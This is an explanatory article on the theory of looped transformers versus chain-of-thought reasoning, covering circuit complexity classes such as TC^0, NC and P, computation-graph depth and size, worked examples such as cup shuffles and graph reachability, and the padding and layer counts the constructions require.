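# Looped transformers versus chain-of-thought on parallel and serial tasks

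## Two ways to give a transformer more computation

A transformer is the type of neural network used in essentially all of today's large language models. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, regardless of how hard the question is. Some tasks require a long sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, and the sequence can be too long to complete in one pass through the layers. A developer then has two ways to give the model more computation. Looping runs the model's internal state through the same layers again. Chain-of-thought (CoT) has the model write an intermediate result as text, read it back and continue from there. Choosing the wrong method can multiply the waiting time for an answer or leave the model unable to reach it.

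### One forward pass

A transformer works on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. It maps each token to a vector of d numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the initial hidden state at that position, and each layer updates every hidden state in two steps.

A transformer layer first applies attention, which carries information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position (see the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). It scores position j for position i by the dot product of i's query with j's key, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and gives position i the weighted average of the values. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass. At the end of the pass,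 the model converts the last position's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

Most current language models are decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Adding a token therefore changes nothing at the positions before it. The model can store the keys and values of those positions in a key-value cache and run its layers only for the new position, which makes generating long texts practical.

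### Why a fixed stack runs out

A transformer layer processes all positions at once, which is why transformers train quickly on parallel hardware. But within one forward pass, only later layers can use a layer's output. The longest chain of dependent operations is therefore proportional to the number of layers, regardless of input length.

Suppose the input is a list of n shuffles of five cups, and the question is whether every cup ends where it began. A person would follow the shuffles one at a time, in n steps. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, argued that if a function requires one step per input element, a transformer of any fixed depth T fails on some input longer than T. It is hard to tell which functions those are, because some step-by-step computations can be shortened a great deal and others apparently cannot. Deciding whether a string holds an odd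 number of ones also seems to take n steps, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, found that one layer is enough in practice.

Computer scientists measure this with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a directed graph without cycles that takes bits as input. Each node, or gate, applies a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT to the values that reach it. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through, one after another, on its way to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can operate simultaneously, so depth corresponds to parallel running time and size to the amount of hardware. A threshold gate, which is stronger, tests whether at least k of its inputs are 1, for some fixed k. The class TC^0 contains the problems that threshold circuits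 can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length n.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC^0, provided that its numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of length n. Researchers usually prove such a bound by building a small constant-depth circuit for each part of a layer and connecting the circuits, so that a constant number of layers gives a constant total depth. The circuits need threshold gates because attention has to average n numbers. The assumption about bits is fairly generous, since a model needs log n bits just to tell n positions apart. With a constant number of bits, the limit is tighter. Li and colleagues placed such transformers in AC^0, the version of TC^0 without threshold gates, whose circuits cannot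 determine whether most of their input bits are ones.

The cup problem is beyond this limit if NC^1, the class of circuits with logarithmic depth and at most two inputs per gate, is larger than TC^0, as most complexity theorists believe. The problem is among the hardest in NC^1. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed under the same conjecture that evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo a prime is also beyond the limit. The fixed stack fails on these expressions because too little of the arithmetic can be done in parallel, even though the total amount is small.

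### Appending and overwriting

The TC^0 proof does not cover a model that reads its own output, or one whose number of layers grows with the input. Chain-of-thought uses the first opening and looping the second. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, define them side by side. For chain-of-thought, let x be the input tokens and let TF return the next token. Then

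f(0) = x,  f(k+1) = f(k) · TF(f(k)),

where the dot means "append". After T written steps the sequence has n + T tokens, and the answer stands at its end. For a looped transformer, let h(0) be the vectors of the input tokens and let TF return a new hidden state for every position. Then

h(k+1) = TF(h(k)),

and the sequence keeps its length. Many designs loop only the middle of the stack. In Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, the model has s initial layers, r layers that it repeats d(n) times, and t final ones, so an input of length n passes through s + r·d(n) + t layers. The depth grows with the input while the number of weights stays put.

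Each chain-of-thought step adds one token and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the cache stays valid and the model computes only one new position. The token returns little information to the first layer, about 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000. The cached keys and values carry more, but a value from layer 20 is available only to higher layers at later positions. Only the token brings a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Li and colleagues call this the crucial step of their construction because it resets the depth of that result to zero.

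A loop updates every position at once and returns whole vectors to the start of the block without reducing them to tokens. Each loop also overwrites the hidden states, so the layers have to preserve whatever the next loop needs. In most transformers each layer adds its output to a running sum, so values left over from one loop can corrupt the next. Merrill and Sabharwal had to build explicit erasing operations into their looped constructions to prevent this.

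A loop over the whole sequence takes far more arithmetic than one cached written step, but Xu and Sato count them as equal because, they argue, their delays are similar. Reading the cache keeps the memory busy and leaves the processors mostly idle, while a loop uses the processors. This seems reasonable for one user with a moderate input, but probably less so for a very long input or for a server whose processors are already busy with many requests.

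*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a hybrid of the two methods called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model appends the last hidden state of the last position to the input, where a token's vector would normally go. As with written steps, the sequence grows, the cache remains usable, and the passes must run one after another. But each step carries forward a full vector, which can't be read as text. Coconut and looping are both forms of latent reasoning, in which the intermediate computation stays in hidden states.

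Looping predates chain-of-thought prompting. Dehghani and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as the Universal Transformer, partly because ordinary transformers failed on strings longer than those in training. They trained on strings of length 40 and tested on length 400. On copying, their model got 91% of characters right, against 53% for an ordinary transformer, but it reproduced only 35% of the strings without error. They also sketched the first theory of looping, arguing that the model can simulate any Turing machine if it has enough memory and the number of loops grows with the input. Nye and colleagues instead had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then showed that a handful of worked examples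 in the prompt was enough to elicit such steps, at least in models of around 100 billion parameters. In 2023, Feng and colleagues supplied an early theory of chain-of-thought. They constructed a constant-size, five-layer transformer that writes out the full derivation of any arithmetic expression in their task, and they attributed its success to an "effective depth" that grows with the number of written steps.

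### What blank tokens add

A developer can also append blank symbols, called padding tokens, to the input before the model starts. They contain no information but serve as workspace, adding width to the computation without adding depth. Because they are all fixed in advance, the model can process them in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that n^k blanks let the model assign one position to every combination of k places in the input and check a condition at all of them simultaneously. With polynomially many blanks, a transformer of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC^0.

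In a related 2022 test, Wei and colleagues prompted a model to output a row of dots before answering, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy on word problems was about the same as without the dots. Li and colleagues take this result as consistent with the theory's prediction, since a dot brings no intermediate result back to the first layer. But the test supports the theory only weakly, because nobody had trained the model to compute anything at the dots.

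### From TC^0 up to P

Letting circuit depth grow slowly with the input length n gives a hierarchy of classes. TC^k contains the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth on the order of (log n)^k can solve. For an input of a million bits, log n is about 20. The union of these classes is NC, the problems that polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time. P contains the problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it by a simple conversion, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P.

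| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC^0 | constant depth | Are more than half of n bits ones? |
| TC^1 | depth of order log n | Is there a path between two nodes of a graph? |
| NC | depth of order (log n)^k for any fixed k | Multiply a long list of matrices |
| P | polynomial time, no limit on depth | Find the edit distance between two strings |
| P-complete | the hardest problems in P | Given a circuit and its inputs, find its output |

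In their work on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that looped transformers with polynomial padding and on the order of (log n)^d loops recognize exactly TC^d. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that once each position has at least on the order of log n bits in total, changing the type of attention or adding width leaves the class unchanged. Keeping the precision of the individual numbers constant, however, lowers the class from TC^d to AC^d, which has the same depth but no threshold gates.

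Almost every impossibility result in the field rests on a conjecture. Mathematicians have proved that AC^0 is smaller than TC^0, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question of whether TC^0 is smaller than P as open. The theorems also differ in uniformity. Some, including those of Li and colleagues and of Xu and Sato, permit a different network for each input length. Unless a rule ties these networks together, they can have built-in answers that no algorithm could compute. Uniform results require a simple procedure that generates all the networks, and the strictest ones use a single set of weights for all lengths, as a real model does.

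### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All of these theorems concern expressive power, the set of functions that a type of model can compute under some setting of its weights. A positive result means that suitable weights exist, usually because the authors constructed them by hand, but it does not guarantee that training will find them. A negative result covers every possible setting of the weights, so no training method can overcome it.

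However, negative results based on TC^0 apply only to inputs that are long enough. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 ordinary layers suffice to decide whether a path connects two nodes in any graph of up to 128 nodes, and that 80 layers suffice for up to 2.1 billion nodes. The TC^0 limit matters more than the second figure suggests, because the construction also needs n^3 padding tokens, or about two million for a graph of 128 nodes.

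In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether transformers can learn in training what their theory shows is possible. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences from a close relative of the cup problem and recorded n, the length of the longest prefix on which a model still reached 95% accuracy. The number of layers needed was roughly 4.8·log2(n) − 15.8 (r² = 0.93). Each doubling of n therefore took about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in their theoretical construction with separate weights for each layer and 8 in their looped one. Widening a six-layer model helped far less than adding layers. On the fitted lines, 24 layers of width 512 reach about 310 tokens, while six layers of width 1,024 reach about 30. These figures come from the best of several training runs at each setting, so they show what training can find with some luck. No model shared weights between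 layers, so the results concern added depth in general rather than looping specifically.

Training a looped transformer with a learned stopping rule can fail even when weights that solve the task exist. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports on a Universal Transformer that had to learn when to stop looping as it decided whether one node of a graph can be reached from another. In theory, a number of loops logarithmic in the size of the graph is enough. But the trained model's loop count barely grew on test cases that needed more depth than the training examples, and its accuracy was no better than chance from 8 hops onward.

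## Measuring a task: total work and longest chain of dependencies

Before training anything, a developer can make an initial choice between a looped transformer and chain-of-thought by drawing the task as a computation graph. Xu and Sato define this graph as a more general form of Boolean circuit, whose nodes hold symbols from any finite alphabet instead of bits and apply functions from a fixed list instead of logic gates.

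The developer then measures the graph's size and depth, as for a circuit. Size, counting the input nodes, gives the total work, and depth gives the length of the longest chain of dependencies. Both numbers depend on what counts as one operation, so Xu and Sato require that a feed-forward network of polynomial size can compute each node's function. Without a condition like this, the whole task could count as a single node.

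### Eight shuffles of five cups

In the cup problem with eight shuffles, the five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so the alphabet needs 120 symbols, one for each possible shuffle. The only function is multiplication, which combines two consecutive shuffles into one with the same effect. Suppose the first four shuffles swap the cups in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5, and the last four repeat these swaps.

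If we apply the shuffles from left to right, the first turns the row ABCDE into BACDE. Seven multiplications then give BCADE, BCDAE, BCDEA, CBDEA, CDBEA, CDEBA and CDEAB, so the cups do not end where they began. Each multiplication needs the result of the one before, so the depth is 7.

The alternative is a balanced tree, which multiplies neighbours first:

- In round 1, four multiplications happen at once. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 has the effect of moving the cup in place 1 to place 3. Swapping 3 and 4 and then 4 and 5 moves the cup in place 3 to place 5. The other two pairs give the same two results.
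- In round 2, two multiplications happen at once. Each half of the list turns out to move the cup in place 1 to place 5.
- In round 3, one multiplication joins the halves. Moving the front cup to the back twice turns ABCDE into CDEAB.

The tree also takes seven multiplications (4 + 2 + 1), but its depth is 3. Both graphs have 15 nodes. The tree gives the right answer because multiplying permutations is associative, so the placement of the brackets doesn't matter. A solver can therefore combine shuffles 7 and 8 before it knows where any cup is. With 1,024 shuffles, both graphs have 1,023 multiplications, but the left-to-right graph has a depth of 1,023 and the tree has a depth of 10.

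### Node by node or layer by layer

Xu and Sato prove two theorems by construction. For any family of computation graphs of polynomial size, there is a chain-of-thought model that computes the output in a number of written steps proportional to the graph's size, and a looped transformer that computes it in a number of loops proportional to the graph's depth.

The chain-of-thought model computes each node after the nodes it depends on. The vector for each position encodes which function comes next and where to find its arguments. One attention head per argument fetches its value from an earlier token, the feed-forward network applies the function, and the model writes the result as the next token. For eight shuffles, this takes seven written steps on either graph, because the model writes one result at a time even when several could be computed in parallel.

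In the looped model, the hidden state at each position has a slot for every node in the graph. The slot contains the node's value and a flag that shows whether the value is ready. Attention first copies the whole input into every position. Each loop applies the functions of all the nodes at once and keeps only the results whose arguments were ready. After k loops, all nodes at depth k or less have their values. Up to constant factors, the eight shuffles take seven loops on the left-to-right graph and three on the tree.

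### A much larger model

The looped construction needs far more parameters. In the chain-of-thought theorem, the number of parameters is at most proportional to what the node functions require. In the loop theorem, that number is multiplied by the size of the graph. By the formulas in the proofs, the chain-of-thought model needs hidden states of about 400 numbers, whether the list has 8 shuffles or 1,024. The looped model needs about 2,000 numbers per position for 8 shuffles and about 250,000 for 1,024.

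This comparison somewhat favors chain-of-thought because Xu and Sato leave its position vectors out of the parameter count. The chain-of-thought construction stores the graph's connections in these vectors, one for every token it will write. Li and colleagues define position vectors as trainable parameters, and by that definition the chain-of-thought model also grows with the graph, although more slowly.

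The looped construction is also wasteful, because every position does the same calculation on its own copy of the graph. Xu and Sato chose it to isolate what the loop contributes, and they note that spreading the work over the positions could reduce the width. A year earlier, *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) had proved the loop theorem only for graphs in which each node has a bounded number of arguments and parallel evaluation never needs more than about n values in memory at once. The chain-of-thought theorem in that paper needed no memory condition, because the text grows with every step.

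Both of the newer theorems allow a different model for each input length, which can make even an uncomputable task solvable. In an example from Svete and colleagues, all computer programs are numbered, and the task is to decide, from a string of N ones, whether program N ever halts. No algorithm can do this for every N. But a separate circuit for each length needs to store only one bit, the right answer, so a suitable family of circuits exists. This allowance is harmless for the shuffles, since a short program can construct the balanced tree for any length. It would matter for a task whose graphs follow no simple rule.

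Merrill and Sabharwal's padded loops handle all input lengths with a single set of weights because they encode the graph in the data. Blocks of padding tokens first compute a description of the right circuit, one symbol per block. Further loops then read this description and evaluate the circuit layer by layer. A larger graph requires more padding but no more parameters, so the multiplied parameter count comes from one particular construction and is not a general requirement of looping. The hardware still has to process all the padding.

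### Redrawing the graph

The shuffles already showed that one task can have graphs of different depths. With other tasks, a shallower graph exists but requires more work.

Consider a formula that starts with a number x, multiplies it by a1, adds b1, multiplies by a2, adds b2, and so on for eight rounds, all modulo a prime:

((x·a1 + b1)·a2 + b2)·a3 + b3 …

This formula has 16 operations, and each needs the previous result, so its depth is also 16. But two consecutive rounds have the same effect as a single round that multiplies by a1·a2 and adds b1·a2 + b2. Computing these two numbers takes three operations with a depth of 2 and doesn't require x, so the rounds can be combined in pairs, as the shuffles were. Three levels of pairing, followed by one multiplication and one addition to bring in x, take 23 operations with a depth of 8.

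For 1,024 rounds, rebalancing the formula lowers its depth from 2,048 to 22 but raises the number of operations from 2,048 to 3,071. A chain-of-thought model should therefore follow the lopsided formula, which has fewer operations, and a looped model should follow the balanced version, which has less depth.

In this example, the shape of the formula is known in advance. When the formula is the input, a single graph has to evaluate every formula of a given length, however lopsided. A graph of logarithmic depth can also do that, because evaluating arithmetic expressions reduces to evaluating Boolean formulas, as Xu and Sato note, and that problem is in NC^1.

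Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another, offers a choice of three depths. The usual method fills in a table. Let D(i, j) be the edit distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Then

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ),

where c is 0 if the two characters at i and j match and 1 if they differ. The values with i = 0 or j = 0 are known at the start. For two strings of 16 characters, the table has 16 × 16 = 256 cells. Filling it row by row, one cell at a time, takes 256 steps.

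Each cell depends only on the cells directly above, directly left, and diagonally up and to the left. Cells with the same value of i + j lie on one anti-diagonal and do not depend on one another, so a loop can fill them together. Since i + j runs from 2 to 32, there are 31 anti-diagonals and the depth is 31. The chain-of-thought model still needs 256 written steps.

A still shallower method treats the problem as a search for the route with the fewest edits across a grid of 17 × 17 = 289 points, where each move is either an edit or a match. A route from corner to corner has at most 32 moves, and the solver needs five rounds instead of 31. It first finds the best route of up to two moves between every pair of points, then the best of up to four, eight, 16 and 32 moves, each time joining two shorter routes at the best midpoint.

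However, each round involves about 24 million combinations of start, midpoint and end. A round is a single shallow layer only if one node can take the minimum of 289 numbers. If nodes have two inputs, each round is about ten levels deep, so the five rounds together are deeper than the 31 anti-diagonals. Threshold circuits can find such a minimum in constant depth. Xu and Sato, citing a 1990 algorithm by Apostolico and colleagues, use the reduction to shortest paths to place edit distance in TC^1. For strings of 1,000 characters, the simple doubling method needs only 11 rounds, against 1,999 anti-diagonals, but each round involves about 10^18 combinations. More careful algorithms need much less work.

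The depth of any one graph is thus only an upper limit on the loops a task needs, up to a constant factor. In 2025 Xu and Sato proved that looped transformers with sufficiently wide hidden states can solve a problem using on the order of T(n) loops if and only if threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth of the same order can solve it. The number of loops needed therefore depends on the shallowest such circuit, which may still be undiscovered.

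The size of a graph is likewise only an upper limit on the number of written steps needed. Li and colleagues proved that a single written step can simulate an entire constant-depth threshold circuit if the size of the hidden states can grow polynomially with the length of the input. A developer may therefore shorten the chain by merging several small operations into one node.

### Sorting tasks by their shallowest known graph

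Complexity theorists have already done this search for many standard tasks. The table uses one new class, NL, which contains the problems a computer can solve with on the order of log n bits of memory if it is allowed to guess. Deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another is among the hardest problems in NL, and all of NL lies within TC^1.

| Task | Work by a standard method | Class | Depth of the shallowest known graphs |
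|---|---|---|---|
| Product of n permutations of five items | n − 1 multiplications | NC^1-complete | order log n |
| Value of a formula with n operations | n operations | NC^1-complete | order log n |
| Reachability in a graph of n nodes | one look at each edge, up to about n^2 | NL-complete, in TC^1 | order log n |
| Edit distance of two strings of length n | n^2 cells | in TC^1 | order log n |
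| Output of a given circuit with n gates | n gate evaluations | P-complete | no polylogarithmic depth known |
| Satisfiability of Horn clauses of total length n | order n operations | P-complete | no polylogarithmic depth known |

Horn clauses are mostly rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Some state a fact, and others forbid a combination of facts. To check whether all the clauses can be true together, a solver starts from the stated facts and applies the rules until nothing new follows, then looks for a forbidden combination among the facts it has. One rule may become usable only after the solver has applied thousands of others, and no one knows a general way to shorten this sequence.

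The work column doesn't predict a task's class. Circuit evaluation and Horn clauses need less work than edit distance, but only edit distance has a shallow graph. Tasks that look alike can also belong to different classes. Evaluating a formula looks almost the same as evaluating a circuit, but each intermediate result in a formula feeds only one later operation, while in a circuit it can feed many. Copying the shared parts turns a circuit into a formula, but the number of copies can grow exponentially. If each of 50 gates in a row uses the previous result twice, the formula contains the first gate about 2^49 times.

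A loop can therefore save many sequential steps on the first four tasks, where the known constructions need only logarithmically many loops. It saves much less on the last two, because their known graphs are deep as well as large.

### Two meanings of "inherently serial"

Researchers use "inherently serial" for tasks on both sides of this divide. Li and colleagues apply it to three tasks in their experiments, which are multiplying permutations of five items, repeatedly squaring a number modulo p, and evaluating circuits. A transformer of constant depth probably cannot solve any of the three without written steps, but they differ a great deal in how far parallel processors can help. Permutation products need only logarithmic depth, while circuit evaluation is P-complete.

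Cryptographers conjecture that n repeated squarings modulo p take about n sequential steps, even with polynomially many processors, if p meets certain conditions, such as being the product of two suitable primes. Li and colleagues used a prime p below 1,000 and acknowledged that their version does not quite meet those conditions. Because p is prime, a solver can use Fermat's little theorem to reduce the exponent 2^n modulo p − 1 before raising the number to a power, which takes far fewer than n multiplications.

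Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use the phrase in a stronger sense. They call a problem parallel if it belongs to TC^k for some k, and inherently serial otherwise. The permutation product is therefore parallel, while circuit evaluation is inherently serial if NC is smaller than P, as most theorists believe. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) uses a similar phrase, "inherently sequential reasoning problems". Its examples of problems that a transformer cannot solve with a logarithmic number of written steps, under the usual conjectures, include graph reachability and a P-complete problem about linear equations. By Liu and colleagues' definition, graph reachability is parallel, and the linear-equations problem is inherently serial if NC is smaller than P.

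The stronger meaning of "serial" is more useful for choosing between loops and written steps. A task that is serial only in the weaker sense can't be solved in a single pass through a fixed stack, but looping may suit it very well. A polylogarithmic number of loops can't solve a P-complete task in general unless NC equals P, even with the polynomial padding that Merrill and Sabharwal allow.

Liu and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that a problem is probably inherently serial if it seems to have a linear computation graph, in which each step depends on the ones before. This rule is unreliable. The product of permutations has such a graph when read from left to right, and so does the lopsided formula, yet neither is inherently serial. A better test is whether a solver can combine later steps before it knows the results of earlier ones. It can for shuffles and linear rounds, because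 combining two of either gives another of the same kind. No one knows of a similarly compact summary for an arbitrary piece of a circuit.

Liu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to grade-school word problems, which they consider likely to be inherently serial because solving them resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit. This resemblance does not prove that the problems are P-complete, and the usual benchmark problems take only a handful of steps. They also caution that these classes describe the worst case, and that a parallel method may cover most instances in practice. Circuit evaluation, for example, is P-complete only because the circuits may be arbitrarily deep. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if every circuit in a task has a depth of at most (log n)^d, on the order of (log n)^d loops are enough. It is therefore worth measuring the depth of typical instances as well as looking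 up the task's class.

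## Tasks that can be split up: how few loops are enough

A few loops are enough for a task with a shallow computation graph, but shallowness alone doesn't determine how many layers each loop contains or how much padding it works on. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out both for graph reachability and regular languages by building looped transformers layer by layer.

### Reachability: joining half-paths

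The input is a directed graph with n vertices, a start s and a target t, and the question is whether a path leads from s to t. Following edges one at a time can take n − 1 steps. In the construction of Merrill and Sabharwal, each loop instead doubles the length of the paths found so far, for all pairs of vertices at once. Let B_l(i, j) be true if the graph has a path of at most 2^l edges from i to j. Then

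B_0(i, j): there is an edge from i to j, or i = j

C_(l+1)(i, k, j): B_l(i, k) and B_l(k, j)

B_(l+1)(i, j): C_(l+1)(i, k, j) for at least one vertex k

C records whether two half-paths meet at k. The rounds miss no paths, because every path of at most 2^(l+1) edges has a middle vertex that splits it into two paths of at most 2^l edges.

Take nine vertices in a row, with an edge from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to 9.

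- At the start, B_0 is true for the eight edges and for each vertex paired with itself, which makes 17 of the 81 pairs.
- Round 1 joins single edges. Vertex 1 now reaches 3 through 2, and 24 pairs are true.
- Round 2 joins paths of up to two edges. Vertex 1 reaches 5 through 3, and 35 pairs are true.
- Round 3 joins paths of up to four edges. Vertex 1 reaches 9 through 5, and 45 pairs are true. No more can follow, since no edge leads backwards.

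Each round tests all 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 triples. For the pair (1, 9) in round 3, only k = 5 works, because 4 is too far from 9 and 6 is too far from 1.

The theorem calls for ⌈log2 n⌉ loops, where the brackets mean rounding up. For nine vertices that is four loops, one more than the example needed. The last loop is unnecessary whenever n − 1 is a power of two, because a path that never repeats a vertex has at most n − 1 edges. If a developer knows that no shortest path between connected vertices is longer than D edges, ⌈log2 D⌉ loops are enough. For example, a network of a million vertices with D = 10 needs four loops instead of 20.

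Each loop consists of two layers. In the first, every padding token stands for one triple (i, k, j). One attention head looks up B(i, k), another looks up B(k, j), and the feed-forward network checks whether both are true. In the second layer, the position for the pair (i, j) attends equally to the n padding tokens that share its i and j, and averages their values. The average is at least 1/n if both are true for at least one k and 0 otherwise, so the network compares it with 1/(2n). For the pair (1, 9) above, the average is 1/9 and the threshold is 1/18.

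The model also needs 17 layers before the loops, mostly to work out which pair or triple each position stands for, and one layer after them to read off the answer for s and t. The total is 18 + 2⌈log2 n⌉ layers for n vertices, or 26 for nine vertices.

### The price of n^3 padding tokens

For nine vertices, the input has 81 tokens for the table of edges, 729 padding tokens and ten tokens to name s and t, which is still manageable. For 128 vertices, there are two million padding tokens, and a standard attention head that scores every pair of positions computes about 4.5 trillion scores in each layer. An ordinary search program would look at each of the 16,384 entries in the table of edges at most once.

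The construction reduces the sequential part to seven loops but requires far more total work. With a limited number of processors, much of that work can't run in parallel, so each loop takes longer. The loop count is a good estimate of waiting time only when the hardware can hold the padding and process it in parallel.

Decoders need more blank positions, because some heads in the construction attend to later positions, which a decoder can't do. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in their work on padding that a decoder can imitate such heads if each layer gets its own copy of the blank positions, with each copy attending to the one before. For 128 vertices and 32 layers, that comes to nearly 70 million tokens.

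### Regular languages: combining neighbouring segments

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading each string once from left to right. Tracking the five cups is a task of this kind, with one state for each arrangement.

As with the shuffles, a solver can combine neighbouring steps, because each symbol maps every state to a next state, and two such maps combine into one. Suppose a machine looks for the letters "ab" in a string of a's and b's. It starts in state 0, is in state 1 if the last letter was an a, and stays in state 2 once it has found "ab". We can write the effect of a segment as three digits, which are the final states when the machine starts in states 0, 1 and 2. The letter a is 112 and the letter b is 022.

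For the string bbbaabaa, the first round combines neighbouring letters into bb = 022, ba = 122, ab = 222 and aa = 112. The second round combines these into 122 for the first half of the string and 222 for the second half. The third round gives 222 for the whole string. The machine therefore ends in state 2 from any starting state, which means the string contains "ab".

In the transformer, the last position of each segment stores the segment's map. In each round, that position fetches the map of the segment to its left and looks up the combination of the two maps in a table built into the feed-forward network. Every second segment end then drops out, and an end marker collects any segment that has no partner. The task needs no padding, because the partial results fit in the positions of the string itself. But the table can be large, because a machine with q states has up to q^q maps, or 27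 for three states and ten billion for ten, although many machines use far fewer. The number of maps does not depend on the length of the string, so it does not affect the asymptotic result, but a real model still has to store the table.

With shared weights, one round takes eight layers, and the whole model needs 8⌈log2 n⌉ + 9 layers. Most of the layers in each round determine which positions stay active. A looped block has the same weights in every round, so it has to count the active positions to the left and test whether the count is even. If each layer has its own weights, the developer can write the round number into them, and the model needs only 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers.

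The same pairing works for any associative operation. If b layers can combine two items, on the order of b·log n layers can combine n of them. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether a block of b layers can multiply even two matrices with unrestricted whole-number entries, because the table approach fails when the set of possible matrices is infinite.

### What a fixed depth can handle

Most deployed models have a fixed number of layers. We can also use these formulas to find an input length that such a model can certainly handle with suitable weights.

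| Task | Layers for input size n | Largest n with 32 layers | Largest n with 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular language, separate weights | 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 | 64 | 262,144 |
| Regular language, looped block | 8⌈log2 n⌉ + 9 | 4 | 256 |
| Reachability, looped block | 2⌈log2 n⌉ + 18 | 128 | 2.1 billion |

The paper's introduction gives 107 instead of 64, and 440,000 instead of 262,144, because it leaves out the rounding. Setting 4·log2 n + 5 equal to 32 gives n = 107, but a string of 107 symbols needs seven rounds and therefore 33 layers. The figures in the formal corollaries are too low because they include a whole extra round for rounding, so they guarantee only 54 symbols and 64 vertices at 32 layers.

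The middle row shows how much sharing weights can limit a model. A looped model with 32 layers of computation can handle only four symbols by this construction, because eight would require 33 layers. For long inputs, sharing weights about doubles the depth needed, which matters less for a looped model because it can run longer.

All these limits are guarantees from particular constructions, and other weights may do better. They also depend on idealized attention, in which a head attends only to its best matches and weights them equally.

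### Why the loops match TC^d exactly

For tasks that the two constructions don't cover, a developer can rely on the exact match between TC^d and the problems that transformers with polynomial padding can solve in order (log n)^d loops. To establish this match, Merrill and Sabharwal have to prove that the looped transformers can solve every problem the circuits can, and no others.

Each pass through the block is a fixed-depth transformer, so a constant-depth threshold circuit can simulate it. Stacking one copy of this circuit per loop gives a circuit with depth on the order of (log n)^d.

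For the other half, Merrill and Sabharwal used complete problems, which are to their class what P-complete problems are to P. This avoids the infeasible task of building a separate transformer for every problem in TC^d. A reduction is a simple conversion that translates another problem in the class into a complete one. A model that can carry out the reductions and solve one complete problem can therefore solve the whole class, by translating each input and solving the result.

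The proof then uses the fact that padded transformers of fixed depth can compute everything in TC^0, which includes a very simple type of reduction. Reachability is complete for NL under these reductions, and the half-path construction solves it in logarithmically many loops. So padded transformers with logarithmically many loops can solve every problem in NL. They can therefore also compute a stronger type of reduction, which covers any conversion that an ordinary program can perform with on the order of log n bits of memory.

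Under these stronger reductions, the complete problem for TC^d is to evaluate a written-out threshold circuit of depth (log n)^d on a given input. A looped block of two layers can do this. Every gate starts with the value "undefined". In the first layer, each reference to a gate fetches that gate's current value. In the second, each gate averages the values its references fetched. The average shows whether all, some or most of the gate's inputs are true, which is enough to compute an AND, OR or majority gate. A gate with an undefined input stays undefined for another loop. The output gate has its value after as many loops as the circuit has levels.

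Looped transformers with padding can therefore solve every parallelizable task, but probably no P-complete one. Using the same number of chain-of-thought steps instead of loops achieves much less, because a transformer with order log n such steps remains in TC^0.

In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Svete and colleagues tested how much this result depends on the idealized model. If each position has enough bits, only the number of loops and the precision determine the complexity class, and constant precision lowers it to AC^d. Even polynomial width changes neither class, and precision beyond order log n adds nothing. A developer with sequential time to spare should therefore use it for more loops.

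The loss from constant precision is also limited. Reachability still needs only logarithmically many loops, because each round checks whether any midpoint exists, which doesn't require counting them.

Svete and colleagues proved the result for both idealized attention and softmax attention, the type used in real models. Their softmax models can reproduce the idealized ones' behavior exactly, but the sharpness of the attention must be set separately for each input length. Whether a single softmax model with fixed weights can do the same at all lengths is still open. The class also stays the same if every layer has its own weights, provided a simple program can generate them, so at this level of detail looping saves parameters without reducing expressive power.

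### How much padding a task needs

The characterization bounds the padding by a polynomial but doesn't give its exponent, and the difference between n^2 and n^6 determines whether a method is usable. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) works out the exponents for context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as balanced brackets and programming-language syntax. The model has to decide whether a fixed grammar can generate a given string of length N.

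| Type of context-free language | Loops | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any | order log N | order N^6 |
| Unambiguous | order (log N)^2 | order N^3 |
| Unambiguous and linear | order log N | order N^2 |

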